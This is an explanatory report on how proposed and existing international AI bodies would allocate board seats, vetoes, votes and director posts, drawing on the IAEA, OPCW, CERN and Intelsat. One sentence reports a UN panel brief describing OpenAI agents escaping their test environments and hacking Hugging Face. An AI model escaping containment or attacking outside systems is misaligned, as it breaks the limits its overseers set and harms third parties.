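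Both treaties also let members withhold information or technology. CERN's members need not share information if they think doing so would harm their security, and the ITER treaty does not require members to transfer technology against their own export controls. Governments would almost certainly insist on similar exemptions for AI. A leading country could then pay its contribution and receive its votes without sharing its best methods.

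## What the drafts for an AI body propose

Since 2023 researchers have drafted several treaties for an AI regulator or a joint AI laboratory, borrowing from the Security Council, the OPCW and Intelsat. Most of the drafts describe computing limits or inspections in much more detail than the board. Three drafts list the countries that would hold power, but each list is different, and only the United States is on all three.

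### Two treaties against superintelligence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. The model treaty that accompanies the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing and put large clusters of AI chips under inspection. An International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the treaty. It would have an assembly of all members, a board of 15, and a staff under a director.

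The board has the same make-up as the Security Council. Five seats go to the Council's permanent members, and the assembly elects the other ten by region for two-year terms, half of them each year. The treaty calls the first five seats "designated", but they are in effect permanent, because they have no end date and their holders don't have to meet any criteria. An annex would set out how the regions share the elected seats. The assembly could revise the annex on the board's recommendation, which is much easier than amending a treaty.

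Each member has one vote and nobody has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority. Appointing or recalling the director needs a two-thirds majority, as does exempting some kinds of training from the limits, such as training for medical technology. If all 15 members vote, eight of the ten elected members can carry an ordinary decision against all five permanent members, and all ten can choose a director whom the five oppose.

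Two months after the book came out, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It shares many articles with the book's treaty but has a different board. The board starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when both agree. Either can also veto any decision of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The draft has no assembly.

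### What the veto would change

If researchers discovered a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing power, the director under both drafts could lower the legal limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the board approved it. The board in the book's treaty would try for 24 hours to reach agreement, then decide by a majority of those voting. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could let the lower limit lapse by withholding its consent.

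A deadlock would leave the original limits in force, so neither country could loosen them alone. But a fixed limit gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a two-year deadlock, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. The agreement's restrictions on research into better training methods should slow this trend, but the two countries would also have to agree on any changes to those restrictions.

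The veto matters even more for challenge inspections, which both drafts borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. At the OPCW, such an inspection goes ahead unless the board stops it, but under the book's treaty it can't begin until a majority of the board (eight of 15 members) approves it. A suspected country on the board could block an inspection if seven other members also declined to vote for it. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the book's articles on the board and on inspections don't bar that country from voting on its own case.

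Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each refuse inspections of their own sites. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that a veto in an AI body should come with a way to stop powerful members from shielding themselves, as they can on the Security Council. The MIRI draft's article on the board has no such safeguard.

Scher and colleagues rely instead on the United States and China watching each other with their own intelligence services. No training run above a certain size could start anywhere until an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved it in writing at the site. This should work fairly well for data centres that a country has declared. But challenge inspections are mainly for undeclared sites, where the veto could do serious damage.

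The case for a veto is strongest when the board has to punish a violation. If the board in the book's treaty finds one, it can require a country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which may include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Eight of 15 votes would be enough. It's hard to imagine the United States or China accepting that, since the great powers insisted on a veto in 1945 before they would accept a body with comparable authority.

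*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, by the research organisation Forethought, quotes a general account of this trade-off. Requiring a larger majority makes decisions harder to reach, but it reduces the number of states that the others can outvote and exploit. The two drafts are close to opposite ends of that scale. A board could also use different rules for different decisions, such as letting a minority start an inspection but requiring a large majority for sanctions.

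### The reasons for a board of two

Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". In 2025 they estimated that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

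These figures are good evidence that no agreement can work without the United States and China, but they are a less convincing reason to leave everyone else off the board. The two would have about two years to bring all other potential developer countries under rules they had no vote on. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to do this by using their influence, offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions where necessary.

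They also want to keep the agreement flexible by limiting the number of countries that must consent to a change. A board of two can move quickly when its members get along, but it can stop working altogether when they don't, as happened with the commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty. That commission consisted of American and Russian officials and decided by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States reported in January 2023 that Russia had not met for a session since October 2021. The following month, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. A dispute over Taiwan could disrupt an AI agreement in the same way.

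The MIRI draft's notes compare its proposed board to the "Board of Governors" of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, presumably meaning the IAEA's. The New START commission is a much closer match, because the IAEA board has 35 members and no veto.

More countries might join the board later if both existing members agree. Scher and colleagues say they don't want to prejudge who sits on it, but they mention states with great power or "specific leverage over AI development" as likely additions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the board as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, so no other country is assured a seat.

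The board could invite other members of the agreement to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they would not vote, like Ghana and Tunisia at the IAEA in 1962. Members without a board seat would have a review conference every three years, but only the board could approve amendments. They would pay nothing, because the board's members would fund the regular budget, whereas every member contributes under the book's treaty.

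The approval rule for training runs would probably cause the most resentment. A university in Brazil could not start even a medium-sized run until an American and a Chinese official had both signed. The rule gives Washington and Beijing a strong guarantee, but it also gives each of them control over other countries' research.

### Laboratory plans without a board

Some of the best-known proposals do not specify a board. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The proposal includes no provisions for a board, seats, terms or votes.

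The draft suggests that the United States and China might champion the project with a first group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that every country could take part. Many countries would join the ban on development outside the laboratory. The laboratory would choose only a few people for the most sensitive research, based on expertise, security and, where possible, international balance.

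A related policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), says the laboratory would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Without a board, it's hard to know what that would mean. A laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would have to decide when a system was safe enough to release and who could use it first. Before signing, a country giving up its own research would surely want to know who would make those decisions.

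Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, openly leaves the institution for later. Members would promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency that enforces a limit on training. This postpones a lot, because the agency could also raise the limit or lift it entirely if it had strong evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Until then, all members would meet at least once a year to review the limit. They would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes, so the draft relies on the Council's arrangements instead of choosing its own.

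### Votes for investors

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific, though it calls itself a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details. It builds on Forethought's study *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Under the 2026 proposal, nine countries would found a joint project and stop training frontier models outside it. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, qualify because chip production depends on them.

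Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, and its voting power would depend on how much it invested. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries that obey the rules, whether or not they join, and offers the remaining 23% to new investors. Companies could buy equity but would get no vote.

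The eight smaller founders would average less than 2% each. If they split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below 1% and lose its seat on the board of a project it helped found. Pooled seats like Intelsat's would solve this.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide most matters alone and block anything. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the system, what values the AI should have, when to deploy it and whether to change the treaty. The nine founders together have 67%, which is just enough. In the main proposal, two-thirds of the founders must also agree, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight.

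The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out that second condition, possibly by oversight. The United States could then find the 15 points it needed among new investors, without the support of any other founder. If companies bought all of the last 23%, and only equity with voting rights counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It could then make every major decision by itself, including changes to the treaty. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares, if unsold equity didn't count either.

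Forethought also proposes two protections that may matter more than the votes. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The encryption would make it hard for a country with 52% of the votes to run the models alone, even if it ignored a vote it had lost.

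The American majority is meant to make the plan acceptable in Washington. Forethought argues that an international project can bring most of its benefits if other countries have a real say over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. It leaves China out of the founders because it assumes the United States would refuse to include it, though China could join later as an investor.

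Countries outside the group could also join another body. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), the body founded in Shanghai is based on the assumption that many states will prefer an organisation whose only membership requirement is sovereignty.

All of this would be interim, as Intelsat's first agreement was. Permanent rules would follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's permanent agreements ended the American majority. The founders of an AI project couldn't count on the same outcome, because a treaty change would need American votes, and a country that had just built AGI would need partners less.

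Two related plans use temporary advantages to attract members. *Harnessing AI* proposes "significant temporary economic and voting advantages" for states that join early and for superpowers. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes economic and decision-making benefits for the first seven AI laboratories and states to join. Latecomers would find other members' temporary extra votes easier to accept than permanent seats. The founding treaty would have to set the expiry date, though, because members with extra votes would have a strong reason to extend them.

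### Seats for countries that lead in AI

Both draft treaties against superintelligence would give permanent seats to the two leading AI countries. Neither has a test of AI capability for gaining or losing a permanent seat. Forethought's plan has a test, but it measures investment rather than capability.

Wasil and colleagues see the IAEA's mix of designated and regional seats as a precedent. They think an AI body will need to represent the whole world while recognising the role of the leading AI powers. They leave the design to future research, so they don't say how many seats each group should have or how to decide who leads.

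*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) comes closer to a test for membership, although it concerns a series of diplomatic meetings. It proposes that a core group of leading AI countries choose the hosts. Membership in the group could depend on a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over companies that build the most advanced systems, its share of expert talent and its regulations. The leading companies would also take part. The membership criteria are sensible, but members would have to agree on how to weigh them, which the IAEA's members never managed to do with their own list.

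A body that only gives advice can avoid some of this with a large council. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council of 40 states for the UN's scientific panel on AI.

None of these drafts would replace the whole board every year. The book's treaty comes closest, with five of its ten elected seats up for election each year, but two-thirds of the board would stay on. Those five seats might also keep the same members, because the treaty's article on the board doesn't ban immediate re-election. The yearly meeting Miotti proposes would keep the computing limit up to date without changing who governs.

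### Are the permanent five the right countries?

The Security Council's five permanent members are a poor match for the countries that lead in AI. MIRI's summary puts the United States and China ahead of everyone else by a substantial margin. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. France has Mistral, which builds capable models but isn't at the frontier. Russia has no developer near the frontier, and Western export controls limit its access to advanced chips. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also train large models but would have to compete for elected seats.

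Expertise in testing AI is spread more widely too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the members of an international network of government AI safety institutes: the United States, Britain, France, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, Germany, Italy and the European Union's AI office.

The list looks even worse when it comes to the supply of AI chips, which both treaties depend on controlling. Belfield notes that one to three companies dominate many steps in making these chips. By comparison, each item of nuclear equipment under export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce most AI chips. South Korean firms lead in the fast memory those chips need, and Japan and Germany supply other essential equipment. None of these four countries is a permanent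 member of the Security Council.

The Netherlands would get a particularly bad deal. Under the book's treaty, the Dutch company ASML would need the agency's approval to sell a machine, even to another member country. Yet if 190 countries joined and took equal turns in the elected seats, the Netherlands would sit on the board for about two years in every 37, while France and Russia would always be on it.

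A better argument for the permanent five is based on enforcement. Both treaties would allow attacks on illegal data centres as a last resort, and all five countries have nuclear weapons. If Russia sheltered a banned project, other countries could hardly bomb the site, so they need Russia's cooperation however weak its AI industry is. Scher and colleagues make the related point that the permanent five and other strong states will join only if an agreement suits their security and economic interests. But the enforcement argument would also add India to the list, because it has nuclear weapons and more people than any other country.

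Using the existing five would also save the founders an argument over criteria. Giving Russia a seat would be a small concession, because the book's treaty has no veto and Russia would have one vote in 15. The larger problem is the countries the treaty leaves out. The founders could fix that by adding a few seats for chip-producing countries, which would come up for renewal regularly in case production moved elsewhere.

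### Taiwan's position

Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but it isn't a member of the United Nations and most governments don't recognise it as a state. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would have a permanent seat under both treaties.

Under both treaties, only members may own or operate advanced AI chips and factories that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. If China kept Taiwan out and the other members applied that rule literally, they would have to stop production at Taiwan's factories, which supply almost everyone. Any workable agreement therefore needs an arrangement for Taiwan from the start.

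Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it has said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and open its chip factories to inspectors.

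This would solve the legal problem but put Taiwan at a disadvantage. Taiwan's chip factories are its main source of influence abroad, whereas its nuclear plants were never important to the world economy. It would have to open the factories to a technical body whose decisions China could veto, and would have no vote itself. It couldn't join the board's discussions even as a guest, because the draft allows the board to invite only parties to the agreement. Taiwan would have to rely on the United States to use its veto on Taiwan's behalf.

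Forethought leaves Taiwan out of its founding group to make it more likely that China will join. Taiwan could still invest later under the name "Chinese Taipei", and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, might be able to buy equity itself. But only countries get votes, and the plan doesn't specify whether Taiwan would count as one.

The World Trade Organization is a more generous model because it admits customs territories as well as states. Taiwan joined as a full member in 2002, just after China. An AI body could similarly accept any government that controls its own chip exports. China might resist giving Taiwan a vote in a body that can approve military action, but it would have less reason to object if the body only set standards and tracked chips.

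### The drafts compared

| Draft | Seats | Who qualifies | Term | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 15 | Security Council's five permanent members, plus ten states elected by region | No end date for the five; two years for the ten | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 2 at first | United States and China; others if both agree | No end date | Each member |
| Forethought | One for each country above the investment threshold | Countries with more than 1% of the investment | As long as the country keeps its share, under interim rules that end by 2045 | None by name, but the United States can block any decision |
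| Hausenloy and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti | Left to later negotiation | Left to later negotiation | Left to later negotiation | Left to later negotiation |

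## How two existing AI bodies chose their members

None of the bodies in those drafts exists, but governments have set up two other international AI bodies. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly filled the 40 seats on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai that July, apparently gives every member a seat on its council, so it didn't have to choose among them. The panel only advises and WAICO has no power over AI companies, so states had less at stake than they would with a regulator's board, but the panel's list of experts still went to a contested vote.

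### The rules for the UN panel

The panel's main job is to publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field. The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their countries.

The Secretary-General first publishes the selection criteria and issues an open call for candidates. Governments can nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration" but doesn't have to accept them. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them.

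The resolution's criteria are outstanding expertise in AI or related fields, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes. The Secretary-General must also consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. The nationality limit guarantees at least 20 nationalities on the panel and holds the United States and China to two members each, which is probably fewer than either would get if expertise were the only criterion.

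The resolution doesn't set weights for its criteria. The UN had one official weigh them and asked states to vote only on the result, which avoided the kind of argument over weights that the IAEA's members never settled. States would be much less willing to trust one official to fill seats on a board that could order inspections.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't specify which interests would disqualify someone.

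### Independence from governments and companies

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence the panel. The rule on nominations looks like a compromise, since governments can nominate experts but can't insist that they be chosen.

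Both sides had a reasonable argument. Governments are more likely to use a report if they took part in the process, but they may distrust its findings if they think other governments chose the scientists for political reasons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles this by giving governments and scientists separate roles, but its assessments take six or seven years, and the AI panel has to report every year.

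The rules allow government employees to serve on the panel. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, lists government among the sectors the panel's members come from, along with universities, companies, civil society and international organisations. Members from government are supposed to give their own views, but they may find it hard to contradict their employer in public.

Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. The limit of two people per affiliation stops any one company from taking many seats, but it doesn't cap the industry's total. There is a case for including some of them, because companies do much of the most advanced research and outsiders can't see all of it.

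The panel has already published findings that embarrass a leading AI company. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described in a September 2026 brief how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is an encouraging sign that the panel is independent, but one brief about one company isn't enough to prove it.

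### The vote on the 40 names

The panel had more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, or about 65 for every seat.

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's rules without a vote in August 2025. When the list of members came before it on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

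The United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted", but the reasons it gave were about the UN's role, and choosing different experts would hardly have answered them. It called the panel and the UN's annual meeting on AI governance a "significant overreach" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. It also warned against regulating or stifling technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

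Guterres replied to this kind of criticism by stressing that the panel helps countries with little expertise of their own. He said independent scientific advice would let all states take part "on an equal footing", Newsday reported.

Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated. It said this person had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised the possibility of a conflict of interest. Ukraine otherwise supported the panel and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it. But the General Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine couldn't vote against only that expert.

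Voting on the whole list stops countries from rejecting their rivals' candidates one at a time. At the OPCW, where states stand individually, Russia has lost four elections in a row. With a single list, though, a country that has a sound objection to one candidate can do little about it unless it is willing to reject everyone. An AI body could keep this system but let the assembly send back a name by a large majority.

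### Politics, expertise and where the experts trained

Critics of the panel's selection have two opposite worries. One is that regional balance and government nominations could crowd out expertise. With 65 candidates for each seat, the Secretary-General could probably meet the balance requirements without choosing weak scientists, although the number of candidates doesn't show how many were well qualified. After the vote, the United Kingdom didn't challenge the choice of experts but said the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and rigour. It urged members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. The resolution has no such rules because, according to Oweke, governments couldn't agree on them.

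The opposite worry is that the panel is less diverse than it looks. Its members come from all five of the UN's regions and include nearly equal numbers of men and women. But Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion article by a former IAEA employee, says more than two-thirds of them come from richer countries or hold a second nationality in one. It also says that most members studied at elite universities in North America and Europe, and that most work for institutions in richer countries or for multinational technology companies.

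That count probably overstates the problem, because it treats a Kenyan who also has a British passport the same as someone who has lived in Britain all their life. Mexico's delegate, by contrast, saw a "solid balance" of technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives, and welcomed the fact that members came from countries at different levels of technological development.

The point about employers is harder to answer. The resolution asks for geographical balance but doesn't require members to live or work in their countries of nationality. An expert who left a poor country at 18 may know little about how its hospitals or schools use AI today. But many experts leave because research at home lacks money and equipment, as Envoy acknowledges, and the UN can't fix that by choosing a different panel. The UN could reserve some seats for people who work in developing countries, though it would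 then have fewer candidates.

According to the same article, the number of small island states and smaller African countries that didn't vote is a sign of quiet dissatisfaction. In all, 72 of the UN's 193 members neither voted nor abstained. Not voting is weak evidence of discontent, because small delegations often miss votes for practical reasons. Uruguay, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

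All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution doesn't stagger them or say whether members can serve again, so the panel could lose all its experienced members that day. Guterres's successor would draw up the next list, but there may not be one, because the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate during the session that begins in September 2027.

### WAICO: a council with no seats to share out

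WAICO's founding agreement creates only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The Council can't make decisions unless two-thirds of all member states are present, which implies that every member has a seat. Like CERN's Council, WAICO's is both an assembly and a board. It elects a chair at its annual meeting, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution".

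The Council tries to decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The table applies this rule to different numbers of members, assuming one vote each and no abstentions.

| Members | Must be present | Votes to pass if only that many attend | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
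| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |

The first row matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that one vote could then be enough to pass a decision. Two-thirds of two votes is more than one, so he seems to have rounded down, but a single vote would be enough if the other member present abstained. His larger concern, that three countries could start running an organisation that many more had signed up to, is sound.

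Those three would also have an early say in the rules. The Council adopts the financial regulations, sets each member's contribution and approves applications to join, and it will presumably write its own rules of procedure. China will probably ratify early, so it could help make these decisions before most of the other signatories join. Those later members could change the rules, but only by consensus or with two-thirds of the votes.

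### China's influence without extra votes

Magliveras mentions no permanent seat, veto or extra votes for China or the other first signatories. If all 37 current signatories joined and attended, China would need 24 other countries to pass a decision without consensus, and 12 others to block one. The 13 African signatories could block a decision by themselves.

China has other sources of influence. It proposed the organisation and will host the headquarters in Shanghai. Members will pay according to their contribution classes at the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, although the Council may also consider their level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can accept extra money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's aims. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members.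 If members can give extra too, China could pay for much of the work.

China also has a lot to offer individual members. At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI weather-warning system, according to the BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). These offers come from China, not WAICO, but a government hoping to benefit might hesitate to vote against China on the Council. The studies of American aid to elected members of the Security Council give some reason to expect this.

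Outside experts disagree about what China wants from WAICO. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 describes WAICO as a venue for making China's state-centred approach to AI seem normal. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly brings together work that China already does with individual countries. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through the models and infrastructure that members adopt than through documents. If she is right, equal votes on the Council won't limit China's influence much.

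Equal votes are also a small concession for China because WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, share research and align technical standards, all in the civilian field. Being outvoted on a training programme would matter much less to China than being outvoted on whether to send inspectors into a Chinese AI laboratory. China's acceptance of equal votes in WAICO therefore doesn't show that it would accept them in a regulator.

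### Who joined and who stayed out

The 29 countries that signed on 16 July became WAICO's "founding members", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, by Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

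| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Africa | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Europe | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The regional grouping is from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. China is the only country on the list with companies close to the frontier of AI. The list does not include the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

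Any state can apply, and the Council can admit non-members as observers. But eligibility alone gives a leading AI country little reason to join. The United States doesn't need WAICO's training, and it would have one vote in an organisation based in China, its main rival. Magliveras thinks the organisers were mainly interested in Asia and Africa, and possibly Latin America. He doubts that the European Union will ever join, partly because it has its own AI law.

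Developing countries have different things to weigh. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, so they may gain useful help while giving up little. They don't have to wait for a turn on a board or persuade a regional group to accept them. Kazakhstan, which spent more than 30 years trying to join a regional group at the IAEA, was among the first to sign.

### The September call for a stronger body

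On 21 September 2026, two months after the signing in Shanghai, the office of Finland's president issued the call to explore an international body for frontier AI. The proposed body could set and enforce standards, which neither the UN panel nor WAICO can do. Twenty countries and the European Union backed the call, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counts 21.

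The call does not specify who would sit on a board. That was probably sensible for a first step, since the signatories would have had trouble agreeing. Germany, for example, might want seats for countries with advanced industries, while South Africa might want more seats for Africa. South Africa had also signed the WAICO agreement, so at least one government saw no conflict between the two projects.

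Neither the United States nor China joined the September call, but their positions on international governance are very different. Two days after the call, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation reported that China responded from the opposite position. At its Shanghai conference in July, China had supported a central role for the UN and called for a global framework based on consensus. China may have stayed out of the call because it preferred the UN or WAICO, or because it didn't want a body that could enforce standards on its companies.

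The United States and China have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents. This suggests that they can cooperate when they choose the subject and no other country has a vote, much as they would on the two-member board in the MIRI draft. The countries behind the September call would need to offer the two governments something that a bilateral deal can't, such as inspections in third countries that neither could carry out alone.

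They could try at the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs are expected to work towards common positions on priority issues there. But the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the meeting legitimacy while making agreement harder. The United States has called the Dialogue an overreach.

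## How directors are chosen and removed

A board that meets a few times a year depends on its director for most of what it knows. The IAEA's director appoints many of the senior staff and oversees the recruitment and training of inspectors. Wasil and colleagues call the selection of the board and the director the most consequential part of the agency's governance. Governments have fought hard over such posts. The United States succeeded in getting the OPCW's director removed in 2002 but failed to get the IAEA's director removed in 2005.

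| Body | Who appoints the director | Votes needed | Term | Early dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Board, with the assembly's approval | Two-thirds of board members voting | Four years, no limit on renewals | No procedure |
| OPCW | Assembly, on the board's recommendation | Two-thirds if there is no consensus | Four years, renewable once | No procedure, but the assembly did it in 2002 |
| CERN | Council | Two-thirds of all members | Usually five years | Two-thirds of all members |
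| ITER | Council | All seven members | Five years, renewable once | All seven members |
| United Nations | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | Nine of 15 on the Council, with no veto | Five years by custom, renewable | No procedure |
| Treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Board | Two-thirds | Four years, renewable once | Two-thirds |

### How the IAEA chose Amano and Grossi

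The IAEA's board votes on the agency's director by secret ballot. Any member state may nominate a candidate, who need not be one of its citizens, according to InDepthNews (2019). A candidate needs 24 votes if all 35 board members vote, or 23 if one abstains.

That difference decided the 2009 election. The Himalayan Times (2009) reported that Yukiya Amano of Japan was the Western states' candidate and that developing countries seemed to favour Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. On 26 March Amano led three ballots but got at most 21 votes, according to World Nuclear News' *Voting begins for next IAEA chief* (2009). The next day he beat Minty by 23 to 12, one vote short of the majority he needed. The board then voted yes or no on each man, and Amano was again one vote short, with 22 in favour and one abstention. World Nuclear News' *Start again in Vienna* (2009) reported that the chair then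 invited new candidates.

The board tried again on 2 July. After it eliminated a third candidate, Luis Echávarri of Spain, Amano beat Minty by 23 to 12 in three ballots, the same result as in March. In a final yes-or-no vote he again got 23 votes, but this time one member abstained. The abstention lowered the number he needed to 23, according to World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009), and so ended a deadlock of more than three months.

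Amano died in office in July 2019, and his successor's election was much faster. The IAEA (2019) reported that in the first formal ballot Rafael Grossi of Argentina got 15 votes, Cornel Feruta of Romania, the acting director, got 14, and Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso got five. With Zerbo out, Feruta led 17 to 16. Grossi then went ahead 20 to 14, and on 29 October he won 24 to 10, with one abstention, according to Webb and Kimball (2019). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the United States and Brazil had backed him from the start. Because the ballot was secret, nobody can be sure which countries switched their votes.

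A two-thirds rule stops a narrow majority from imposing its candidate, but it also lets 12 of the 35 members block a candidate. On the 2025–26 board, the Western countries and their allies had enough votes to defeat the budget, so they could also have blocked a candidate.

Reappointment is usually easier than a first appointment. The board reappointed Amano by acclamation in 2017. It did the same in 2023 for Grossi, whose term runs to 2 December 2027 (Šrámek, 2023, *Statement by the Chair of the Board of Governors*). The statute sets no limit on terms. Sigvard Eklund served for 20 years and Hans Blix for 16.

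### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the members renewed it by acclamation until May 2005, with American support. By January 2002 a new US administration wanted him removed.

Washington accused Bustani of mismanaging money, trying to remove his Australian deputy and threatening five countries with punitive inspections. It also complained that he had offered OPCW inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq despite members' objections. The State Department said the organisation was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. Bustani blamed underfunding, including a 2001 budget that he said the United States had imposed, and told reporters he had been "too independent". *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) sets out both sides.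 Inspections had clearly suffered, but underfunding could explain that as well as bad management could.

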